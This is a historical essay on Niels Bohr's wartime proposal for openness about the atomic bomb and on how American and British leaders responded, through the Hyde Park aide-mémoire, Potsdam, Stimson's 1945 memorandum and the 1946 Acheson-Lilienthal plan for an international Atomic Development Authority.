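On 22 May, Bohr followed up by sending Churchill the letter describing the project's progress. Near the end he apologised in case he had given the wrong impression at their meeting, and insisted that he had not meant to comment on how the statesmen had arranged the joint enterprise. Churchill had apparently taken him to be criticising the Quebec Agreement. Bohr then told Churchill that the president saw both grave dangers and unique opportunities in the project, and hoped the two leaders could find ways of handling it for the benefit of all mankind.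 He did not mention the Soviet Union, and a reader who did not already know his proposal could hardly have worked it out from this letter. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

### The case for keeping the secret

The meeting went badly because Bohr whispered and the invasion was approaching. But Churchill also had serious reasons for opposing the idea, and he still opposed it four months later, after several people he trusted had recommended it to him.

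Churchill wanted Britain and the United States to keep the bomb to themselves, first to win the war and then to secure the peace. According to the Department of Energy, he feared "the threat from the east", and Cherwell had told the Americans that Britain saw the bomb primarily as a way to restrain the Soviet Union after the war. Even if the lead was temporary, as Bohr pointed out, it could still be very valuable to Britain, because the victors would settle the borders and governments of Europe within a few years of Germany's defeat, with the Soviet army in the middle of the continent.

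Britain's share of the monopoly also depended on American consent. Churchill had spent much of 1943 trying to get Roosevelt to honour earlier promises to share research, and he regarded the Quebec Agreement as the best terms he could get. Eleven days after seeing Bohr, he wrote to Cherwell that the association with the United States "must be permanent". Britain could have lost its place in the project if a member of its team had told American secrets to the Russians, or had even seemed likely to.

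Telling Stalin about the project was also risky, because nobody could take the information back if he went on building a bomb in secret. Kimball writes that Roosevelt knew by September 1943 at the latest that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The spying gave little reason to expect that Stalin would welcome inspectors, but it also meant that keeping quiet protected little. Kimball suggests that Roosevelt might have kept quiet anyway because telling Stalin about the bomb and then refusing to share it would not have calmed Stalin's suspicions and might have started an open quarrel. Bohr meant to avoid this by having the envoy offer talks on control, but Stalin could still have asked for the designs first.

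The British also had recent experience of exchanging secrets with Moscow. Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, describes an agreement of September 1942 under which Britain and the Soviet Union promised each other information on weapons. British officials came to feel that they were giving much more than they received. The Soviet side even refused them details of an air-expansion turbine designed by Kapitza. The agreement also required each government to give a reasonable justification for refusing a request. If the Russians had asked about atomic energy, the British would have had to explain that they had promised the Americans to say nothing, which would have revealed the Quebec Agreement. Only days after sitting in on Bohr's meeting with Churchill, Cherwell recommended letting the exchange wither.

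Turchetti argues that these treaties largely explain why Bohr failed. They do explain why British officials found his proposal so inconvenient, but they could not have stopped Roosevelt and Churchill from acting together, since each needed only the other's consent.

### From Roosevelt's study to Hyde Park

After returning to the United States, Bohr wrote his July memorandum at Frankfurter's suggestion. Roosevelt met him on 26 August 1944, told him how much he appreciated his ideas, and promised to raise them with Churchill at their coming conference in Quebec. Bohr left greatly encouraged. He sent his further note, about using scientists for preparatory work, on 7 September, according to a Soviet journal's introduction to *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA (1944)*.

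Roosevelt and Churchill seem to have put off the subject until after the Quebec conference, when Churchill visited the president's home at Hyde Park, New York. There they initialled a three-clause aide-mémoire, a short written record of what they had agreed. In the first clause they rejected the suggestion of informing the world about Tube Alloys, ordered that the matter stay "of the utmost secrecy", and agreed that when a bomb was ready they might, "after mature consideration", use it against Japan. In the second they promised to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, for commercial as well as military purposes. In the third, as quoted in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and for steps to ensure that he was "responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

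Sources date the document to either 18 or 19 September, and the 19th is likelier. Both dates are possible because Churchill arrived at Hyde Park at eleven in the morning on the 18th and left late the following evening, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit. Roosevelt's copy has "18. 9" handwritten under Churchill's initials. But on the British copy, J. M. Martin, who was travelling with Churchill, wrote "actually 19th" beside the printed date. Admiral Leahy, Roosevelt's chief of staff, was also there, and his account puts the discussion and the initialling after lunch on the 19th.

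Roosevelt did not show the aide-mémoire to any of his advisers. After his death, the American officials responsible for the bomb had no authenticated text of the agreement, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill enclosed a photostat with his letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, after a trusted officer had flown it out to him at the Potsdam conference. The State Department's published version of this copy has a row of dots in place of the clause about Bohr.

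In private, Churchill went further, writing to Cherwell that Bohr ought to be locked up, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Churchill was alarmed by Bohr's correspondence with Kapitza and, to a lesser extent, by Bohr's talk with Frankfurter. Cherwell and Anderson defended Bohr.

The Americans who knew Bohr's work were not worried either. At the White House on 22 September, Roosevelt asked how far anyone had trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had learned about the project. Bush and Cherwell vouched for Bohr and pointed out that he had turned down the Russian invitation. The next day, Bush reported in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that even General Groves saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the more secret parts of the work. The suspicion soon faded, but by then it had ended Bohr's access to Roosevelt. Bohr also wanted to speak to Stimson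 but never did.

Nobody knows why Roosevelt encouraged Bohr in August and then initialed this paper in September. He may only have been polite in August, or he may have given Churchill a paper that committed him to very little, since he could revise it whenever he liked. Kimball thinks he put off decisions until he had to make them, and nobody yet knew whether the bomb would work. Bush left the White House with the more worrying impression that Roosevelt believed he and Churchill could hold the bomb closely and use it to control the peace of the world.

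### What the two leaders rejected

Oppenheimer believed that the first clause rested on "a total misunderstanding" of Bohr. He was right about the method, because Bohr's plan depended on a private approach to Stalin, which an announcement to the world would have ruled out.

The rest of the sentence fits Bohr much better. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected disclosure "with a view to an international agreement regarding its control and use", which was exactly what Bohr wanted. They also ordered the utmost secrecy, with no exception for allies, and singled out the Russians as the people who must not hear anything from Bohr. Telling Stalin privately would have broken their agreement just as a public announcement would have. So although the two leaders misdescribed Bohr's proposal, a correct description would probably not have changed Churchill's answer. It might have changed Roosevelt's, because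 he had seemed to like the proposal when he heard it from Bohr himself.

Bush's record of 22 September shows how badly Bohr's idea had been distorted in Washington. Bush understood Bohr to favour immediate disclosure of the bomb, its use as a threat against Germany, and a postwar peace kept by Britain and America through joint control of it. That kind of peace was close to what Churchill wanted and nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written in July. Bush hedged his account ("I believe", "I judge"), and he had got it from a conversation between Cherwell, who had met Bohr in May, and Roosevelt, who had met him in August. Bohr's habit of writing to avoid offence cannot have helped. His letter to Churchill had praised "the most brotherly friendship" between the British Commonwealth and the United States and left out the Russians.

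### Officials who came to similar conclusions

Bush disagreed with the policy he attributed to Bohr, but his own views matched much of what Bohr actually thought. On 19 September, probably the day of the aide-mémoire, he and James Conant told Stimson that the government would have to release selected information about the bomb project, because a free country could not keep such a secret for long (Atomic Archive gives the date). Three days later Bush told Roosevelt that he expected free publication of the science after the war and hoped the Russians would take part. He also wanted "full disclosure of almost all aspects" once the war ended or the bomb was used, a wording that left room for keeping military details secret.

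Bush was more candid with Stimson, because Cherwell was not in the room. In a second *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), dated 25 September, Bush wrote that he had told Stimson an Anglo-American monopoly might drive Russia to "extraordinary efforts" to build up its own position in secret, and might lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. He argued that complete scientific exchange among all countries would make a secret race much less likely. Stimson broadly agreed but doubted that anyone could get Roosevelt to concentrate on the question for long enough.

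At Stimson's request, Bush and Conant put their case in writing, sending him a memorandum on 30 September about how to handle the bomb internationally. They estimated that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information freely under an international body with wide rights of inspection. Neither Bush nor Stimson ever passed the proposal on to Roosevelt.

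Bush probably reached the views he held in September 1944 independently, although Turchetti credits Bohr with persuading him. Bush's memoranda show that he had badly misunderstood Bohr's ideas, so he could hardly have taken his own from them. His independent agreement would support Bohr's diagnosis better than if Bohr had persuaded him. They still differed about what to do first. Bush and Conant began with technical disclosure and inspection and would have published most of the story once the bomb was no longer a secret, whereas Bohr wanted to tell Moscow before then.

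Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had similar ideas. Their July 1944 paper on the future of atomic research called for an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict. In June 1945, a month before the first test, James Franck's committee argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an agreement on control. It suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations, in a desert or on a barren island. This would have disclosed the bomb's existence to the whole world at once, which was much closer to the suggestion Roosevelt and Churchill had rejected than Bohr's own plan was.

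### The Interim Committee

Roosevelt may never have seen Bohr's second memorandum, of March 1945. When the president died on 12 April, Halifax and Frankfurter were walking in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, talking about the bomb and Bohr's hopes for it. Truman knew almost nothing about the project and nothing about the aide-mémoire.

In early May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on the use of the bomb and on postwar policy. Bush, Conant and the physicist Karl Compton sat on it with officials from the War, Navy and State departments and James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to make Secretary of State. A panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, advised it. The panel met the committee on 31 May, according to Atomic Archive, and a session with industrialists followed on 1 June. Oppenheimer later misremembered the date of the panel's meeting as 1 May.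 He recalled going to the British mission after the meeting to comfort Bohr, who "was too wise and too worldly to be comforted".

The committee could not agree on how long the American lead would last or what to do with it. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Byrnes wanted to push ahead with production as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Russians easier to deal with. Bush and Conant still favoured free exchange of information under international control. As a compromise, the committee tentatively decided to stay ahead while seeking an agreement. On 6 June Stimson told Truman that every country should make its atomic work public and that an international committee should have complete power to inspect. He said the United States would disclose no secrets until that control existed, and that if the Russians refused, the Americans could build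 up enough material to protect themselves.

On 21 June, at the urging of Oppenheimer and other scientists, the committee recommended that Truman tell the Soviet government that the United States was working on the bomb and expected to use it against Japan. It suggested he could add that he hoped for later discussions on making the weapon "an aid to peace". This was the private political disclosure that Bohr had been asking for since early 1944. The recommendation came about six weeks before Hiroshima, which left almost no time for the talks that were supposed to follow.

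Stimson explained his reasons to the British on 4 July. Bundy and Makins (1945), in *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, recorded his fear that Truman might seriously damage frankness among the three allies if he met Stalin, said nothing about the bomb and used it a few weeks later. Stimson had therefore advised Truman to judge the mood of the meeting. If the Russians were frank about other questions, Truman might say that there would soon be an attempt to use an atomic weapon and that, if it succeeded, the allies should discuss how to handle the invention in the interests of world peace. If Stalin pressed for details, Truman should decline to say more.

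Stimson made American disclosure depend on Soviet frankness, reversing the order Bohr wanted. Bohr wanted the Americans to speak first because he thought this would make the Soviets frank.

### Potsdam

The committee had one more chance to influence the Potsdam conference on 19 July, three days after the successful test in New Mexico, when Bush and Conant brought it a tentative proposal for atomic control through the United Nations. Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945) show that the members present, including Bush and Conant, preferred to defer the proposal until after the conference, when the full committee could meet.

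At Potsdam, Stimson lost confidence in his own advice after seeing the Red Army and something of the Soviet state at first hand. He wrote to Truman that no control body could work if it relied on an autocratic nation with a secret political police, and that the United States should consider how its monopoly might help change the character of that state. Byrnes and Churchill opposed saying anything to the Russians. According to Oppenheimer, they all eventually agreed that a few words to Stalin would at least spare them the worst accusations of double-dealing.

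At the end of a session on 24 July, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusually destructive force. Stalin, whose spies had already told him about the weapon, said he was glad to hear of it and hoped the Americans would use it well against Japan. Truman apparently did not say that the weapon was atomic, and he said nothing about future discussions.

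The change of mood at Potsdam seems to explain Truman's vagueness better than the Quebec Agreement, which Turchetti considers the main cause, since Churchill had just reminded Stimson of its terms. The agreement may have contributed, but on 4 July Stimson had described a much fuller statement to Halifax and the other British representatives, and the published extracts of the minutes record no objection from them. Truman made the smallest political disclosure he could and left out the offer to talk, which for Bohr was the purpose of disclosing anything.

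### Stimson's last proposal

After Hiroshima and the Japanese surrender, Stimson changed his mind again. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, Stimson (1945) withdrew the advice he had given at Potsdam. He still thought it important that the Soviet state should change, but he no longer believed that the United States could use the bomb to pressure it into changing. He thought the Russians would resent any such demand so much that an agreement would become less likely.

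Stimson's main argument closely resembled the one in Bohr's March memorandum. If the Americans went on negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", Stimson wrote, the Russians would grow more suspicious and work harder on their own bomb. Whether they needed four years or twenty mattered much less to him than whether they would be willing partners by the time they succeeded. He admitted that his approach meant gambling on their good faith and might let them start production a little sooner, but he thought the risk of deepening their suspicion was greater. He wrote that experience had taught him that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him".

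Stimson wanted the United States, with British backing, to approach Moscow directly. It could offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and to impound its existing bombs if all three governments promised never to use one unless all agreed. The three governments might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. He insisted on keeping the proposal out of any large international conference because he thought the Russians would not take it seriously if it came from many small nations.

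But the memorandum does not provide for inspection. Stimson had adopted Bohr's views on timing and trust without the open world that was supposed to make trust reasonable. Under his plan the Americans would have had to take Stalin's word that he had stopped, and Stimson's maxim about trusting a man is little help with a government that could hide a reactor. Perhaps he expected inspection to come up in the negotiations, since he had included it in his briefing of 6 June. As written, though, his proposal was easier to attack than Bohr's.

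### The cabinet of 21 September

Truman put the question to his cabinet on 21 September 1945, Stimson's last day in office. The Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) briefly records each speaker's position. Stimson said there was no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, saw no alternative to Stimson's approach. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, said nobody could restrain science. Abe Fortas of the Interior Department said the secret would not survive long once industry began to use atomic energy.

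Fred Vinson, the Secretary of the Treasury, led the opposition. He asked why the United States, if it gave away this weapon, should not give away all the others too, and warned that it might give everything and get nothing back. He reminded the cabinet that the country had scrapped much of its navy after the previous war and then ignored the danger of another until the Japanese attacked. Tom Clark, the Attorney General, wanted the country to stay militarily strong, and Clinton Anderson, the Secretary of Agriculture, wanted to keep the secret.

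These three were outnumbered. Seven others sided with Stimson, and three more wanted to wait or study the matter further, one of them after saying that he agreed with Stimson. But much of the discussion was about something Stimson had not proposed. His memorandum concerned stopping production and locking up the existing bombs, while Vinson was arguing against handing over a design. Truman had to interrupt to say that they were considering an exchange of scientific knowledge only, not industrial knowledge. Even that exchange was not central to Stimson's plan. As at Hyde Park a year earlier, an offer to negotiate was treated as a proposal to give away the secret.

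Stimson's supporters tried to correct this in writing. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson noted that Stimson had not recommended revealing to Russia how to make atomic weapons. He added that the experts had no doubt that the Soviet Union could build a bomb unaided in four to twenty years, which would end the monopoly. Acheson also wrote to the president. According to a catalogue summary of his memorandum, listed as *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he called secrecy futile and dangerous because the theory was widely known and no country could protect itself once others had the bomb.

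Truman's view was hard to read. He told the cabinet that relations with Russia were improving and that a lasting peace required mutual trust. But according to a newspaper report of that month, Papers Past's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, Truman believed he could rightly withhold the bomb from Stalin because Stalin had refused to share the secrets of superior Soviet rocket guns and tanks during the war.

The cabinet reached no decision, and Stimson retired the same day. On 3 October Truman sent Congress a message on atomic energy. At the end of the year Byrnes took the matter to Moscow and asked the Russians to support a United Nations commission, the kind of forum Stimson had warned against. Oppenheimer wrote that Byrnes was "touchingly afraid" the Russians would ask him how to make a bomb. They were much less eager to discuss the subject than Byrnes was.

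## Openness in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946

The Russians agreed to a United Nations commission, so the Americans needed a plan to put before it. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that Senators Vandenberg and Connally had asked what the often-heard word "safeguards" meant. On 7 January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee of five to work it out. Dean Acheson chaired it, and the other members were Vannevar Bush, James Conant, General Groves and John McCloy, a Wall Street lawyer who had served under Stimson during the war.

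### Who wrote the plan

The committee decided at its first meeting that it could not judge safeguards without a plan for them to fit into. On 23 January it asked a Board of Consultants to draft one. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, chaired the board. The other members were Oppenheimer, Chester Barnard of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas of the chemical firm Monsanto, and Harry Winne of General Electric. Four of the five managed large enterprises, which may help explain why the board proposed an organization more like a company than a police force.

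Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that the problem at first looked so hard that they expected to list options and recommend none. But they visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists, engineers and geologists, and by 16 March had agreed unanimously on a plan. The State Department published the report on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as policy. It is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after the two chairmen.

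Oppenheimer was the only physicist on the Board, and he had been listening to Bohr since Bohr first came to Los Alamos. Borghi (2019), in *Political Authority or Atomic Celebrity*, credits him with persuading the other members that the internationalism of science offered a solution, as Bohr had argued. Groves recalled, less kindly, that "everybody genuflected" around Oppenheimer. Wellerstein (2012), in *What Bohr told Beria*, also sees Bohr's thinking clearly in the report. He says its central idea was that nobody could run a secret arms race in a world without secrecy.

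Bohr was not the only source of that idea. Bush and Conant, who sat on the committee above the Board, had come to it by 1944, probably without him. A better sign of his influence is the Board's hope that the bomb had created "an opportunity for a collaborative approach", and that governments could apply what they learned from collaborating to other disputes. Bohr had told Roosevelt much the same. However, the Board came to disagree with him about inspection.

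### Why inspection of national plants would fail

Like Bohr, the Board began with the idea of inspection. It considered a treaty under which every country could develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes but promised not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that they complied. After studying the idea for some weeks, the members concluded that such a treaty offered no prospect of security.

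The first difficulty with inspection was that peaceful and military work are the same for most of the steps from the mine to the bomb. A reactor that produces power from natural uranium also produces plutonium. An inspector who finds plutonium there has not found a violation, because the treaty allows the reactor. He would have to show what the owner meant to do with the plutonium, and the owner could change his mind after the inspector left.

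Inspection on this basis would also need many people. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant in national hands. They would have to check people of every rank as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The Board thought Americans would hate this as much as anyone.

The inspectors would need to know as much about the plants as the people running them, because they could not search for a device whose principle they had never heard of. But the Board doubted that people with that much knowledge would take the job. It compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined prohibition squads in the 1920s, and thought that catching cheats was a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

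The Board considered national rivalry more serious than any of these problems. If two hostile countries each own reactors, each must fear that the other is diverting plutonium, which gives it a reason to divert some too. Inspectors might reduce the fear but could not remove it, because the rival would still own a plant that could supply a bomb programme.

This is a real objection to Bohr's open world, because he had explained the arms race mainly by what governments could not see. Even if everyone could watch a neighbour's reactor, the neighbour would be just as close to a bomb. The Board therefore wanted to change who owned the plants as well as who could look at them.

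### Dangerous and safe activities

The Board divided atomic work into two classes to keep the new owner's job manageable. It could do this because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into a nuclear explosive, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both seemed to occur only under special geological conditions, which limited the area to watch. This geological assumption was one of the plan's weaker ones, because nobody had searched thoroughly for such deposits before the war.

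The Board called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could solve with small changes, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though many steps separate it from a finished bomb. Enrichment, plutonium reactors, the plants that extract plutonium, and research on atomic explosives also counted as dangerous.

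Everything else could stay with governments, universities and companies. Hospitals and laboratories could use radioactive tracers without restriction. Small research reactors were safe because they held and produced too little material for a bomb. The Board also wanted to allow large power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, provided they burned treated fuel and somebody checked their design and operation.

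These power reactors depended on the dangerous plants for their fuel. The Board estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of all atomic power would belong to the international owner. The Board expected new discoveries to move the line between safe and dangerous, and wanted somebody to keep re-examining it.

### Denaturing and the correction of 9 April

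The fuel treatment, called denaturing, mixes the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element, which makes it unusable in bombs but still usable in reactors. Uranium-235 can be diluted with uranium-238, for example. No chemical process can undo this, so anyone who wanted the explosive back would have to build a separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, but smaller.

The Board was fairly careful in describing denatured material. It wrote that the material did not "readily" lend itself to explosives and that future developments might change this. But it could not publish the technical facts, and some readers concluded that scientists had found a way to make atomic energy harmless. Groves convened a group of experts to correct them. Twelve signed a statement, including Oppenheimer and Thomas from the Board, and the State Department released it on 9 April. Atomic Archive prints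 it with *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

The twelve wrote that no system based on denaturing alone could be safe. A country would probably need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. Unless other countries were reasonably sure that no such plants existed, they should not count on even one year. The twelve also wrote that in some cases denatured material could still make a bomb, though a much less effective one.

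They did not say which cases, but plutonium was the likely one. Plutonium that stays in a reactor for a long time picks up a second isotope, plutonium-240, which gives off neutrons spontaneously. These neutrons can start the chain reaction before the bomb is fully assembled, so that it blows itself apart with a weak explosion. Nuclear Policy 101's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021) notes that better designs could overcome much of this problem. Designers had thought of some of these designs before the first test in 1945, and American tests proved them in the late 1940s.

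The correction damaged the plan for power reactors. If their fuel was not safe, the large power reactors belonged in the dangerous class, and private companies and national governments would have lost most of the atomic power industry that the Board had promised them. For the mines and big production plants, the Board had counted on denaturing only to make the stockpiles there less tempting.

### The Atomic Development Authority

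The Board proposed to give all the dangerous work to one international body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would be a United Nations agency with its own charter. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could lease denatured fuel from it for their own reactors.

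The plan's main advantage was that it would make cheating much easier to recognise, because inspectors would only have to establish that a prohibited facility existed, not judge a government's intentions. Suppose a geologist finds a new uranium mine in a remote valley. Under an ordinary inspection treaty, he has to find out where the ore goes, and the government can say that it goes to a power station. Under the Board's plan, only the Authority may mine uranium, so any other mine is illegal. The Board called such a mine a "red light", meaning that no further evidence of a violation was needed. The same applied to a plutonium reactor or an enrichment plant.

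The Authority would learn most of what it needed to know from its own work. Its geologists would survey the world for ore, and its engineers would visit licensed reactors to give advice and would see whether anyone had altered them. Because the Authority would also develop new technology, it could hire people who would never have become inspectors and who would recognise a new enrichment method. The Board even wanted the Authority to study bombs, since it could not protect anybody if a cheating government knew more about them than it did.

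This left the problem of undeclared plants. The Board planned no large-scale inspection except for raw materials, because it thought inspecting a whole country's industry would be an unbearable burden. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the government to let the Authority in. The Board did not say what would happen if the government refused.

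The Acheson-Lilienthal report is not entirely consistent about how easily a country could hide a bomb programme. One chapter warns that a vast effort could perhaps be concealed, though measures could reduce the danger. A later chapter says that a programme large enough to matter, from the mine to the bomb, "should be impossible to hide". This may mean impossible once the Authority controlled the ore. If so, the geological survey would be the most important part of the system, and it would have been hardest to carry out in a country the size of the Soviet Union.

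The Authority also had to decide where to put its plants. In 1946 all such plants were in the United States, so other countries had to trust American intentions or build their own in secret. The Board wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations until they roughly balanced. This meant building plants that could make bomb material in countries that had none, probably including the Soviet Union. The Board accepted this because it did not think the Authority could defend a plant against the country it was in. A United Nations guard could be "little more than a token", so the protection would come from other countries having similar plants.

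### What would happen if a state seized a plant

Suppose the plan has been running for some years, and the Authority has a plutonium reactor and an extraction plant in the Soviet Union, with similar facilities in the United States, Britain and a few other countries. Then Soviet troops occupy the Soviet site.

Other governments would know of a Soviet seizure almost at once. Soldiers would have to detain the plant's international staff or send them home, and reports to the Authority would stop. The Soviet government could hardly offer an innocent explanation, because the charter bars any nation from running such a plant for any purpose. The guards could not hold the site, but their removal would be another warning to other governments.

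The Soviet government would now have a reactor, an extraction plant and whatever material was on the site. The Authority would have kept this stock as small as it sensibly could, with as much of it as possible denatured or too dilute for bombs. The Soviet government would still have to produce more plutonium, extract it and make it into weapons. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimates that it would take "a year or more" to have enough bombs to influence the outcome of a war.

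The other powers could use that year to take over the Authority plants on their own soil and start making bombs too, or to act together against the Soviet Union before it had any bombs. The plan included no penalties, but Bernard Baruch added them in the revised version he presented to the United Nations in June. The Board offered warning and a fair start in the arms race that would follow, rather than a guarantee that nobody would build a bomb.

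A government that planned the seizure in advance could shorten the warning by first designing its bombs in a secret laboratory, which is much easier to hide than a production plant. Its designs would then be finished when the race began, while other governments were still deciding whether to join. The Board's estimate was also for enough bombs to affect a war. A government could make a few bombs sooner, and those might be enough to frighten a neighbour.

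In the statement of 9 April, the signatories had warned that denaturing would delay bomb-making by only months if separation plants already existed. They did not discuss seizures, but their warning suggests another problem, because the Authority's own enrichment plants would be separation plants. If a country seized one of these along with a stock of denatured uranium, it could use the plant to undo the denaturing, and the shorter estimate would seem to apply. The Authority could have lowered this risk by keeping denatured stocks and enrichment plants in different countries.

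The value of a year's warning depends on how decisive a surprise attack would be. The Board believed that there was no adequate defence against atomic bombs. A wartime report from the project's Chicago laboratory, quoted in Nuclear Policy 101, compared two atomic powers to two men with machine guns in one room, where whoever fires first is sure to win. Nuclear Policy 101 argues that this holds only if the victim cannot strike back. A country that protected some of its bombs could still retaliate and might deter the attack, so on this argument the Board had exaggerated the danger and asked for stricter controls than it justified. This became the usual view once both superpowers had large arsenals. It was much less reassuring in 1946, because a country without bombs could not retaliate, and under the Board's plan no country would have had any.

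### Research in the open

The Board argued against secrecy much as Bohr did. It wrote that international control meant replacing separate national programmes, which might stay more or less secret, with work "known to the world". It said that secrecy, whatever it hid, "would be a constant source of fear, incitement and friction".

The Board also thought that suppressing research was hopeless. Some people had suggested burying the whole subject and making further work illegal. The Board replied that attempts to stop people from inquiring had always failed, and had led to inquisitions and the Gestapo. It proposed to use curiosity instead, as a jiu-jitsu wrestler uses an opponent's strength. Scientists would want to join the Authority because it would be doing the most interesting work. Its staff would mix with researchers in universities and industry, and would hear about new developments that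 an inspector would miss.

The plan called for openness from the Authority as well as from individual countries. The Authority would recruit from all over the world, and every country would have ways to stay informed about the Authority's work. The Board thought it unwise to exclude outside experts from even the dangerous activities. When the plan was in full operation, it wrote, "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy".

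Taken literally, this includes the design of the bomb. A physicist who had spent three years in the Authority's explosives laboratory could go home to any country knowing how to build one. Like Bohr, the Board relied on controlling the material instead. The physicist's government could not get any without opening an illegal mine or seizing a plant.

Staffing was a weaker point, because the Board assumed that an international recruit could work freely for an international employer. A Soviet engineer with a family in Moscow might have found it hard to report on his own government, as the treatment of Kapitza and Landau suggests. Colleagues from other countries at the same plant would have partly guarded against this.

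### What the United States would tell, and when

Bohr had not explained how two countries that distrusted each other could exchange secrets for access without one of them going first. The Board and Acheson's committee tried to solve this by dividing the American monopoly into pieces. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* separates knowledge from physical things. The Americans could not take back a theory once they had explained it, but explaining it would not move any plants, bombs or uranium out of the country or give anyone practical experience.

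In his letter accompanying the report, Acheson set out four stages of disclosure. The Authority would take physical control in a similar order, first of raw materials, then of the production plants, and finally of explosives.

| Stage | What the Americans would tell | What they would lose | What they would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments discuss the plan | Enough theory to judge whether it could work, and almost no practical know-how | Perhaps a year of their lead | All their plants, uranium, bombs and engineering experience |
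| They ratify it and set up the Authority | Most of the remaining science, and all they knew about finding ore | Their lead in theory, then sole control of their uranium supplies | The plants, the know-how and the bombs |
| The Authority begins industrial production | How to build and run the plants | Their lead in engineering, and in time the ownership of Oak Ridge and Hanford | The design of the bomb |
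| The Authority takes over explosives research | How to build the bomb | Their last atomic secrets, and the weapons work at Los Alamos | Authority plants on American soil |

The table gives no date for the United States to stop making bombs because the plan did not set one. Acheson's committee wrote that the country would have to stop at some stage, but that only the US government could decide when. At the end of the process, no nation would legally own any atomic weapons.

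The first stage mattered most to American critics, because every government in the negotiations would receive the information before any of them had promised anything. Acheson's committee estimated that the information might save a well-equipped country as much as a year on a five-year bomb programme, and seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could finish in five years. This is odd, because Bush and Conant, who both signed the letter, had estimated in September 1944 that the Soviet Union would need only three or four years. Groves, who also signed, had said twenty, so the wording may have been a compromise. The Board thought that nobody could make a reliable estimate without knowing how far a rival had already got.

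The Board had a better argument for accepting the loss. In December 1945 a committee of seven scientists had sorted the project's secrets into three classes. The first could be released at once. The second should be released eventually, because continued secrecy would hold back American science. The third should stay secret unless there was effective international control. Everything the Board wanted to tell the United Nations at the start was already public, in the first class, or in about a third of the second. The Americans would therefore be telling other governments early what their own experts wanted to publish anyway. The Board's and the committee's opinions were not entirely independent, because Oppenheimer sat on both.

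The Board also warned against disclosing too little. Foreign delegates could not judge whether the plan was fair unless they knew enough to see that the Americans were not hiding anything relevant. If the Americans later withheld information the Authority needed, it might never start working. Once governments had agreed on a schedule for disclosure, the United States would be bound to keep to it.

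If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be in a strong position, because some of the plants would always be on its territory. The Board meant this to reassure Americans, but it would have looked different to the Soviet government. The Authority's first task was to get control of raw materials, so foreign geologists would be travelling through the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs and might be making more. The Board treated the order of these steps as a matter for negotiation, which affected whether countries would accept the plan but not whether it would work. The schedule made each step smaller, but the United States would still enter the talks as the only country with bombs. Bohr had warned in 1945 that an offer made late, by a country already ahead, might look like coercion.

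### Bohr's verdict

Bohr was not happy with the plan, according to Oppenheimer, who described Bohr's opinion in lectures and an article nearly two decades later. In the Los Alamos talk that Meade edited, Oppenheimer said that for Bohr the report "was not centered enough on the absolutely central theme of openness". This fits Bohr's refusal in 1950 to join a public appeal to ban atomic weapons. According to Aaserud, he insisted then that any approach had to start from a full exchange of information.

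Oppenheimer replied in The New York Review of Books that the Board had called for an end to secrets, "but it was not all that we said". He added that when the plan reached the United Nations, officers on the American military staff had seen that governments could keep no military secrets if they carried it out. Oppenheimer argued that Bohr would then have had his openness after all.

The text of the plan supports this for atomic energy, but for little else. Bohr had wanted every major industrial and military enterprise open to international control. The Board wanted to inspect as little as possible and hoped that even the geologists would need less access as their surveys advanced. A government could also refuse when a court asked it to open a suspected plant. The report's rules would have let a country keep its tank factories, airfields and codes secret.

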